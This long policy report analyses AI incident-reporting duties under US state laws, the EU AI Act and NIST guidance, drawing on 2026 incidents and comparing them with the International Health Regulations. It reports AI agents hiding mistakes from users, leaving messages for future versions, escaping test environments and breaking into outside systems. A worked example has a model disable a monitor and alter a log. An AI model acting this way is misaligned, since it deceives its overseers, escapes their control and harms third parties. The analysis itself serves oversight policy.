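OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment on 16 September, together with six cases, the earliest from October 2025. The cases included models hiding mistakes from users, writing instructions for future versions of themselves, and using websites and software repositories to pass on information, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI warned that this first set did not cover all the cases it knew of, or show how often or how seriously its models misbehaved.

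Under the framework, any employee can flag a possible incident. Safety and alignment teams investigate it and decide whether it should be published. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes a new process for reporting safety issues inside the company.

This fills part of the gap that the wiki exposed, because "misalignment" is no longer a reason to keep an event from the public. The framework is also meant to get reports out before anyone has fully explained the behaviour. This is useful, given that GM's engineers spent years looking for the exact cause of a fault before the company reported it.

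OpenAI still decides whether to publish, so the framework is a voluntary version of the formal-determination trigger. The process starts when an employee notices something, so nothing gets flagged if nobody reads the transcripts. Global News notes that OpenAI had acknowledged several incidents only after third parties had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

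### The Australian Medicare portal

A week or so later, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that OpenAI agents had entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and obtained both public and non-public files. The agents accessed the portal in June. OpenAI learned of the access in August and notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, in September. According to Tom's Hardware, the notice came 84 days after the access.

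That figure combines two delays. The first, before OpenAI knew of the access, lasted at least 32 days, counting from the last day of June to the start of August. OpenAI could not have reported the access during that time, so the question is whether it should have been reading its agents' records. The Hugging Face breach came to light in July, so for part of that time OpenAI had good reason to look.

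For the rest of the 84 days, OpenAI knew something that the Australian government did not. Some delay is reasonable, because a company that finds a trace of unauthorised access has to work out which system it was, who owns it and which files the agents took. Anthropic needed three days between identifying its incidents and sending its first notices, although it had only three organisations to contact. OpenAI was going through a much larger body of agent activity at the time. A backlog would explain the delay as well as reluctance would, and telling which it was would require the dates on OpenAI's internal messages.

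### One week for the outside reviewers

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the Hugging Face breach. Their 91-page analysis appeared on 26 August, alongside OpenAI's 37-page report. They used about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, to establish how the agents had worked together and why they had attacked. METR thanked OpenAI for the data and called the arrangement an excellent precedent.

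Their assignment covered only events between 7 and 13 July. Set against the other dates, the window looks narrow.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's agents were doing |
|---|---|
| May | Begin leaving one another messages inside OpenAI's systems |
| 24 May | Begin posting on the German wiki |
| June | Access the Australian Medicare portal |
| 16–22 June | Make about 13,000 edits to the wiki |
| 1–2 July | Make their last known edits to the wiki |
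| 7–13 July | Prepare and carry out the attack on Hugging Face (**the period open to the reviewers**) |

Even if the reviewers examined those seven days thoroughly, they could still miss both the wiki and the Australian portal. According to Nolan, the assignment also left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, which continued after the seven days ended. The investigators spent only a few days at OpenAI's offices.

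Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that the terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that even with a longer window, groups such as METR would still depend on the developers for access and might hesitate to risk it. Congressman Casar wrote to OpenAI that the limited scope deeply concerned him.

The choice of dates has an innocent explanation. METR and Redwood had been asked about one attack, most of which took place in that week, and OpenAI's own report did go back further. Investigators of a train crash do not usually review every journey of the previous two months. But OpenAI set the limits of the search and had the most to lose from a wider one, and reported resistance within the company to a wider search makes the innocent explanation harder to accept without more evidence. Whatever the motive, the reviewers'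 silence about May and June is not a finding that nothing happened then.

#### Evaluators inside the company

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the outside evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators will have access to some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including unfinished models, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

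Apollo's part deals most directly with stored records. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. Among other things, it will assess the claim that models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use, which requires examining what the models have already done. OpenAI will give the team access to flagged behaviours, records of past interventions and its monitoring systems.

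The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the promise Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to give outsiders the same access as employees. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These terms make it harder to hide a bad result, but if an employee mentioned that a search was never carried out, Apollo might be unable to publish the remark, since there may be no record to confirm it.

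### California's lawsuit and the 80 losses of control

Also on 16 November, California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to KPBS, that is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

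If the number is right, OpenAI knew of many incidents that it had not published. It disclosed selectively, but the incidents were not quite secret, since OpenAI gave the figure to the state. According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

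According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the figure of 80 refers to cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on any of the allegations. A "loss of control" might be an agent that took over a server or one that opened a web page it should not have. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports and framework it had published since July.

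The complaint says that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped the test environment. Ignoring the signs would be close to concealment, while missing them would be a failure to look. The state does not have to choose between the two at this stage, and the public evidence does not establish which happened.

The state blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which is closer to TD Bank's flat budget than to strategic ignorance. The legal claim does not depend on which explanation is correct. California relies on consumer protection and public nuisance law, and argues in part that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under constant oversight. A company can plead ignorance of an incident if it has said nothing about its monitoring, but if it has advertised that monitoring, its ignorance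 may be evidence that the advertising was false.

The complaint asks for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. But a court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests its models.

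### Delays and gaps in the public record

Manifold Security, which sells security products for AI, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. By 30 October the ledger listed 59, dating from July 2025 to September 2026.

The count comes from Manifold, a vendor that gains if customers worry about rogue agents. It also covers only public cases, so it would miss many incidents in which a security control stopped the agent within seconds and left little to report.

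The median delay between an agent's first action and public disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. As with the Australian portal, a single number doesn't show how the time was spent. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for at least 85 days, then took another six to publish. A strict disclosure deadline would have shortened only those six days. The reports also omit much of what an outsider would need to judge a developer's conduct. Only 24% fully disclosed the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

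As with car crashes, counts of incidents depend on how much each company can see. Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that people can study only the cases that are disclosed. Their list includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in July 2026. The Institute deliberately gave agents internet access and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%). This rate cannot be compared with Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, because the Institute counted any unsanctioned action, whereas Anthropic counted only runs in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems.

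Google has confirmed that its Gemini models hacked three companies earlier in 2026, and Meta has said that it found similar cases. According to Tom's Hardware, Axios reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were going through tens of thousands of incidents. Most had caused no harm outside the companies, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. A developer may be absent from these reports because its models are safer or because it has not searched its transcripts.

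## What AI laws require developers to look for

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report serious incidents, but none of their laws specifies how thoroughly a developer must search its transcripts for them. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to test their most capable models, and a voluntary code commits its signatories to monitoring outside sources as well. A developer that searches less can owe fewer reports under all four regimes, though the difference is smallest in the EU.

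### What counts as an incident in the three states

The state laws apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. All three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of California's law in an archive of AI legislation, gives four kinds:

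- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
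- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three kinds require actual harm. Outsiders will usually notice a death, even if they don't connect it to a model. The fourth requires no harm, so it is the only one that could warn a state before anyone gets hurt. But the evidence of such deception is in the developer's own logs, where outsiders are very unlikely to find it, so a developer that never reads the logs runs little risk of being caught.

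The fourth kind also excludes behaviour seen in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exception is sensible because it lets a developer test a model for deception without having to file a report each time the model deceives. The states will therefore learn of deception only if the developer also monitors its models during ordinary work.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the definition to the break-in at Hugging Face and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every available means to finish their task. It was even harder to establish whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often has to investigate before it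 can tell whether these conditions are met, even though the purpose of a report is to produce that information. A developer that stops investigating early may never have to decide whether an incident meets the conditions.

### When the state deadlines start

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it, but the law does not define "discovering". A developer could argue that it has discovered an incident only once it is satisfied that the incident meets every part of the definition of a critical safety incident. The 15 days would then start at something close to a formal determination.

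New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed the same 15 days, but legislators obtained a stricter rule, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The final wording, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives a developer 72 hours to report after determining that an incident has occurred, or after "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A developer might argue that the word "or" lets it wait for its own determination, but that reading would defeat the purpose of the second test.

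Illinois avoids the problem because the 72-hour reporting period in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts only when the developer learns the facts. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) dates the governor's signature to 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed its breach.

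Had the reasonable-belief test applied to General Motors, the company could not have postponed its report by holding more committee meetings once it had the facts. The test covers only what a reasonable person would conclude from facts the developer has already learned, so it does not extend to constructive knowledge (facts the developer should have learned). An unread transcript is a borderline case. The American crash-reporting order counts information a company has received in any form, but the state AI laws contain no such definition.

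Penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Safety rules that developers write for themselves

Each state requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which is the closest the states come to a duty to look for problems. The framework must describe how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, identifies incidents and manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight.

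The developer decides what to promise in its framework. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained in an analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. If one company's framework promises to review 5% of its agents' transcripts every week and its staff manage only 3%, the company has broken the law. A prosecutor would find it much harder to show a violation by a second company that promises to review transcripts "where appropriate" and reads none, so the first company faces the greater legal risk even though it has looked more.

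New York's wording is slightly stricter. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" these matters, while California and Illinois require a developer to describe only how it "approaches" them.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The laws don't set a minimum number of assessments or an assessment method.

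From 2028, Illinois also requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the work. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), treats the audit requirement as the most notable difference from the other two states' laws.

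The audit covers the Act's section on frameworks and risk assessments. The duty to report incidents is in the next section, so the auditor does not directly check whether the developer reported everything it should have. Because the developer must follow its framework, an auditor could still record a violation if staff had not read transcripts, but only if the framework promised that they would. A later section lets a developer comply through equivalent federal rules only if those rules also require audits of incident reporting. This suggests that the legislators may have thought their own audit was broader than its wording.

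Developers may also learn of dangers from their employees. California and Illinois protect "covered employees" who report dangers, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on any investigation. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a company that assigns few people to this work has few covered employees. General whistleblower laws still protect other staff who report violations.

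### Europe's duty to test and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers must also track serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay. Unlike the state laws, Article 55 requires testing even if a developer hasn't promised to do it.

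A serious incident under the Act is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition also depends on harm, but the thresholds are far lower than 50 casualties or $1 billion.

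*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out measures developers can use to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, Commitment 9 of the safety chapter requires signatories to watch media reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents. They must also give users, third parties and companies that build on their models clear channels for reporting incidents. The first report to the authorities is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Updates are due every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reports must include an analysis of the root cause, so a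 developer cannot file one and then stop investigating.

The Code gives developers two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The time runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

Commitment 9 narrows the gap because some information from outsiders will reach a signatory even if it never opens its own logs. The moderator of the German wiki could have used such a channel if he had known whose agents were posting there. A developer that has received a complaint can no longer claim to have been unaware of it. The channel also raises *q*, the chance of outside detection in the decision rule above, because more of what outsiders notice reaches the developer and then the authorities.

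The commitment helps less with events that leave no trace outside the company. If a model disables a monitor during internal work, no journalist or customer will notice. Only the duties to test and keep track of incidents apply to such events, and it is harder for an outsider to judge how well a developer carries out those duties.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
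| What starts the deadline | "Discovering" the incident | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | Awareness that the model was involved |
| Deadline for most reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Duty to test | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Whatever the framework promises | Whatever the framework promises, with a yearly audit from 2028 | State-of-the-art evaluations |
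| Duty to watch outside sources | None | None | None | Yes, for signatories |
| After the first report | Developer may amend it | Developer may amend it | Developer may amend it | Regular updates, root cause and final report |
| Records | Full versions of redacted documents, for five years | Full versions of redacted documents, for five years | The same, plus audit reports | Incident records, for at least five years |

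In all three states the developer must also alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reporting sections set no minimum period for keeping agents' logs, although a later search for incidents depends on them.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. Law firm act legal's commentary *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the Commission's position that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. The Commission also considers it essential that developers record relevant information continuously, because the early signs of an incident are scattered and easily overwritten. Those signs may be gone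 if a developer starts keeping records only after it learns of the incident.

### One anomaly under four regimes

Suppose that in March 2028 a large developer that has signed the Code is using an unreleased model internally to write software. On 1 March the model switches off a monitor, alters a log to hide this, breaks into another firm's server and copies customer files. Nobody is hurt. A second program raises an alert that the monitor has stopped, and an engineer reads it on 10 March. By 20 March her team has worked out everything that happened. On 2 April the company's safety committee decides that the event shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

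| Regime | Deadline runs from | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| California | 20 March, or 2 April if "discovering" requires a decision | 4 April or 17 April |
| New York | 20 March, or 2 April if the developer may wait for its own determination | 23 March or 5 April |
| Illinois | 20 March | 23 March |
| EU Code | 20 March, if the break-in is a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 March |

The state dates are based on the assumption that a reasonable person with the same facts would have judged the risk as the committee did. If the committee had reasonably decided that the event did not increase catastrophic risk, the company would not have to report it to the states.

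Now suppose the engineer restarts the monitor on 10 March and nobody investigates further. The company knows only that a monitor stopped, and the most likely explanation is a software fault. It doesn't have to report to any of the states. The Code doesn't yet require a report either, although the company might struggle to show that it was tracking incidents as it had promised.

After tracing the intruder's network address, the firm whose files were copied writes to the developer on 5 April. The Code requires the developer to have a channel for such messages. If the evidence is good enough to make the developer aware that its model was involved, the developer must submit its first report by 10 April.

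The same letter may trigger no duty under the state laws. Theft of files without injury or enormous damage does not fit the first three kinds of incident, and the victim cannot know that the model also deceived its developer. The victim can use the states' public reporting channels, but officials must review developers' reports and only "may" review reports from the public. The facts that would create a duty are in the developer's log, and the letter gives the developer a reason not to read it. Refusing to look after receiving the letter would be close to willful blindness, but the reporting duties do not mention that doctrine, so a state would have to persuade a court to apply it.

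### The incentive to weaken an evaluation

Arnold and Llerena also warn about duties that arise only when a developer carries out a risk assessment. They argue that if the law sets no minimum requirements for the assessment, a company has an incentive to skip it or do it less rigorously. The states' requirement that developers summarise "any assessment" of internal use closely fits this description.

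An official might notice if a developer sent no summary for a year. A weak assessment is harder to spot, because the result depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous hacking task in 5% of attempts. The chance of seeing at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 64% in 20 attempts and 92% in 50. A developer that allows only one attempt will usually be able to report truthfully that the model failed. It could also make failure more likely by giving the model fewer tools or testing an early version. Each choice may have an honest reason, such as the cost of computing time, so readers could seldom tell from the published result whether the developer was avoiding an answer.

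Developers also have an incentive not to find results that they wouldn't have to report. A developer's framework may commit it to stronger safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold, and these safeguards can delay a product. State law makes such commitments binding, so a developer that wants to avoid the safeguards can test less thoroughly or promise less in the first place.

Suppose that crossing a threshold would cost a developer $100 million in delayed sales, and that the legal penalty for not having tested properly is $1 million. Under the decision rule, ignoring the cost of the test, testing is worthwhile only if the private loss from late discovery, *D*, is large enough. *D* must exceed $89.9 million if the chance of outside detection is 10%, or $9.1 million if it is 90%, and the penalty hardly affects either figure.

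All three states offer some protection by barring developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A company that gave its model one attempt at hacking and then announced that the model could not hack might not meet the reasonableness requirement. It could avoid the problem by describing the test accurately and claiming less.

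A written assessment can also become evidence in a lawsuit, so lawyers may advise staff not to record a danger in plain words. General Motors' list of words to avoid is an example from another industry. Such advice could keep an auditor from recognising the danger in a developer's files, even if the developer had tested thoroughly.

### Why developers test anyway

A developer has strong reasons of its own to run evaluations. To sell a model, it has to know what the model can do, and its engineers cannot correct faults they have not seen. If a model damages a customer's systems, the developer may lose contracts and harm its reputation. These losses are part of *D*, and for a company with billions in revenue they could easily exceed the sums above. Anthropic's 141,006 reviewed test runs also make it hard to believe that reporting duties will end testing.

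But those runs measured how well models could hack, and Anthropic was slow to notice the break-ins among them. Customers will pay for a more capable model, but they may never learn whether a model misbehaved in the developer's own test environment. Developers therefore have a stronger commercial reason to test capabilities than to search old transcripts. Reporting duties are more likely to discourage searches whose findings would create obligations without increasing sales.

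### The cost of a broader duty

Legislators could close some of these gaps by requiring developers to report every significant anomaly, but that would create a lot of work. If developers sent in 20,000 reports a year and an official spent half an hour on each, reading them would take 10,000 hours, which is full-time work for five or six people. If only 20 of the reports mattered, officials would read 999 unimportant ones for every important one.

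A federal cybersecurity rule has met similar objections. It would require critical infrastructure operators to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that many commenters wanted lighter burdens and clearer definitions. Congress passed the underlying law in 2022, and the final rule was still under White House review on 11 November 2026.

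Arnold and Llerena propose limiting the burden of reporting by matching the detail of a report to the seriousness of the event. A wide range of events would need only a light report, with full reports reserved for a narrow range. Most events could go into periodic reports, which a developer might anonymise and combine. In an emergency, the developer would send a short notice first and the details later. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, adds that rules only the largest laboratories can afford would leave smaller ones less able to find and share dangerous failures. It suggests common templates and shared testing facilities.

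These proposals reduce the cost of filing a report but do less to reduce the consequences of a bad result, which were a hundred times the penalty in the example above. The state laws reduce those consequences a little by exempting incident reports from public-records requests. The public sees only combined, anonymous information in an annual report.

### Federal guidance on "control incidents"

On 16 October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance with a much broader definition. The guidance calls AI "super intelligence" because a recent executive order told agencies to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

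According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), a control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has set. A near-miss is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. An action does not count as uninstructed if an attacker directed the agent to take it.

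This definition does not require harm, deception, or a finding about catastrophic risk. In the example above, the break-in was a control incident on 1 March, whatever the safety committee later decided. The guidance also applies mainly to training and evaluation, where many of the 2026 incidents occurred.

Several of the ten practices are about looking for problems. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should define what each agent may do and plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone out of bounds. They should also test their monitors, work with outside auditors and have a policy for shutting agents down if a monitor fails or shows signs of tampering. An operator following this advice would have been ready to act when the monitor stopped on 1 March, nine days before the engineer read the alert. The agencies also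 want developers to preserve evidence and share incidents and near-misses with the government.

Eurasia Review points out that the guidance creates no new legal duty to report. A developer that follows it will detect more incidents and may therefore have to file more reports under state law, while one that ignores it takes on no further obligations.

The state laws could give the guidance some force, because they require developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national standards and accepted best practice. A developer that writes the ten practices into its framework has to follow them, and from 2028 an auditor in Illinois can check whether it does. A cautious developer could instead mention the guidance without promising to follow it. NIST is planning further work on monitoring, logging and the evidence that incident reports should contain, according to MeriTalk's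 *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. More precise standards would help auditors recognise vague promises.

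## The International Health Regulations and agreements on AI incidents

The European and American AI laws bind companies, but a government may also prefer not to know about trouble on its own territory. The International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties, address this by requiring states to build systems for detecting outbreaks as well as to report them. No agreement between states does the same for AI. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026 but have not published rules on what either must report.

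### From a sick patient to a notification

WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text of the Regulations. Article 5 requires each state to develop and maintain "core capacities" to detect, assess and report events, and Annex 1 lists them. Local health services must be able to detect disease or death above expected levels in all areas of the country. A state has to count illness and deaths in ordinary times to know what level to expect, so the duty to look applies before anyone suspects an outbreak.

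Article 6 requires the state to assess events on its territory using four questions in Annex 2: whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO. A few diseases, such as smallpox and human infection with a new type of flu, are always notifiable.

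The state must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. On its own, this rule would be a formal-determination trigger, and a health ministry could delay its report by delaying the assessment, much as General Motors did with its committees. Annex 1 limits the delay by requiring states to be able to assess all reports of urgent events within 48 hours. If a report of an unusual pneumonia reaches the ministry at 9 a.m. on Monday, officials should finish assessing it by 9 a.m. on Wednesday and notify WHO by 9 a.m. on Thursday.

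| Stage | What the Regulations require | How a reluctant state could still avoid a report |
|---|---|---|
| Sense the event | Capacity to detect unusual disease or death in all areas | Leave clinics without tests |
| Notice the signal | Local services report essential information immediately | Discourage doctors from reporting |
| Investigate | Regional officials confirm the status of reported events | Send nobody, or send them late |
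| Classify | National officials assess urgent reports within 48 hours | Answer "no" to the questions in Annex 2 |
| Report | Notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment | Conceal the result |

Unlike most of the domestic rules described above, the Regulations cover every stage at which an operator could stop short of reporting. Their weakness is that they require "capacity", and a government can have good laboratories but use them sparingly, as the United States did when it relaxed its testing advice in August 2020.

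### Asking about an outbreak that a state has not reported

Article 9 allows WHO to use reports from sources such as newspapers, doctors or other governments without waiting for a state to notify it. A state that finds an infected traveller or contaminated goods from abroad must also tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. Both provisions make outside detection more likely.

Before acting on such a report, WHO must ask the state concerned to verify it. Article 10 gives the state 24 hours to reply and to supply the information it has. At the end of 2019, for example, WHO staff noticed a public statement by health officials in Wuhan about a cluster of pneumonia cases. WHO asked China for information on 1 January 2020 and received it on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline.

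A request for verification makes it harder for a government to ignore a rumour, but the government only has to supply "available" information. If it has tested nobody, it can truthfully reply that it has no confirmed cases. WHO can offer to help investigate, but it cannot send inspectors without the government's consent.

A state that notifies WHO gets some protection. Under Article 11, WHO normally does not make the information generally available to other states until the event meets one of several conditions, such as confirmed international spread. This can delay the consequences of reporting, unless the outbreak is already public.

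### What changed in September 2025

WHO's members adopted amendments to the Regulations in June 2024, which came into force for most states on 19 September 2025. Several are relevant to strategic ignorance. A state that lacks enough information to complete its assessment of an event now "should" keep WHO informed about it; the earlier wording was "may". The same change was made to WHO's role when a state refuses its help, so WHO now "should" share what it knows with other states if the risk is large enough. Both changes weaken the excuse that nobody has established the facts, although "should" is still softer than "shall".

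The amendments also address countries' lack of resources. Health Policy Watch's *US rejection of international rules on health threats is based on inaccuracies* describes a new financing mechanism and a commitment to improve access to medical products. These could make it easier for a poor country to test and give it more reason to expect help if it found something. A new committee of states will oversee implementation, with the role of assisting countries rather than punishing them.

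Eleven parties rejected the amendments, according to Policy Circle. They include the United States and Italy, according to 9colonne's *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*. *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), a statement from the American health department (HHS), claims that the amended rules would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. The text does not support this, since it defines WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice". Lawrence Gostin, an American professor of health law, called the administration's claims "falsehoods", Health Policy Watch reports. States that reject the amendments are still bound by the older version of the Regulations, which already required surveillance, assessment and notification.

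### How far states fall short

States score their own capacities every year on a WHO questionnaire with 35 indicators, each rated from 1 to 5. Governments can overrate themselves, so since 2016 WHO has also organised voluntary joint external evaluations, in which foreign experts review the evidence with national officials.

The original deadline for building the capacities was June 2012, five years after the Regulations came into force, and states could ask for two extensions of two years each. By November 2014, only 64 states, a third of the total, had told WHO that they met the requirements. Another 81 had asked for a second extension, and 48 had not told WHO their position. In more recent self-assessments, the average score across all capacities was roughly two-thirds of the maximum.

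Most of this shortfall probably reflects a lack of money, because laboratories and trained staff are expensive. But the scores don't show whether a country can't afford to look or prefers not to. They also measure what a health service could do, so a government that had laboratories but told doctors not to use them might still score well.

### Omicron and the price of a good laboratory

South Africa had one of the better systems for sequencing the coronavirus, and in November 2021 its scientists found a variant with an unusual number of mutations. The country reported it to WHO on 24 November. The next day, before WHO had named the variant Omicron, Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries. The United States and many others followed within days.

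South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in detecting new variants. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant had already reached the Netherlands before South Africa reported it. Countries that sequenced fewer samples had no variant to announce and faced no ban, even if it was circulating there.

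Governments that imposed bans could argue that even a short delay gave them time to vaccinate more people. The Regulations allow a state to go beyond WHO's advice if its measures have a scientific basis, but it must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours if the measures significantly disrupt traffic. WHO can ask the state to reconsider but cannot fine it or compensate the country that reported. By contrast, American dairy farmers who confirmed bird flu could claim compensation for lost milk.

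South Africa reported Omicron despite the likely consequences, so fear of sanctions does not always prevent reporting. Its sequencing network included university scientists who shared their results quickly, and a government would have found it hard to keep them quiet. When sequencing leads almost automatically to publication, a government worried about travel bans would have to fund less sequencing in the first place. The Omicron case shows why a government might do this, but not how many did, because a country can sequence fewer samples without announcing it.

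### A model of reporting and sanctions

The economists Anup Malani and Ramanan Laxminarayan examined this incentive in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2011). In their model a government has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak. If it reports, it may receive medical help, but its trading partners may sanction it. They may also sanction it if it stays silent, because they suspect it of missing or hiding an outbreak.

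They found that sanctions can encourage reporting if they are imposed for failing to report, and that better detection technology may discourage it, because trading partners take a report more seriously when it is based on a better test. A simplified example with invented figures shows both effects. Suppose an outbreak would lead to sanctions costing $800 million if trading partners were certain of it, and they reduce the sanctions in proportion to their doubts about the test. A report also brings help worth $300 million.

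| Test and sanctions | Net cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test is 50% reliable, no sanctions on silence | $100 million | $0 | Silence |
| Test is 50% reliable, silence costs $250 million | $100 million | $250 million | Report |
| Test is 90% reliable, silence costs $250 million | $420 million | $250 million | Silence |

In the last row, sanctions of $720 million less $300 million of help leave a net cost of $420 million. The government might still buy the better test to guide its own response if it could safely hide the result, but it would have a reason not to buy it if scientists or foreign laboratories were likely to reveal the result.

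Malani and Laxminarayan also found that informal sources, such as press reports and rumours, are less likely to discourage disclosure, because the government does not control them. This finding supports WHO's power to use such sources under Article 9. Sanctioning countries for not reporting is riskier. Border closures did not lead Tanzania to resume publishing its case counts, and sanctions also hurt countries that fail to report because they have no laboratories.

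### The nuclear convention of 1986

States have also agreed to report nuclear accidents, but without a general duty to look for them. On 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion at Chernobyl, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Soviet Union acknowledged the accident that evening. That September, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

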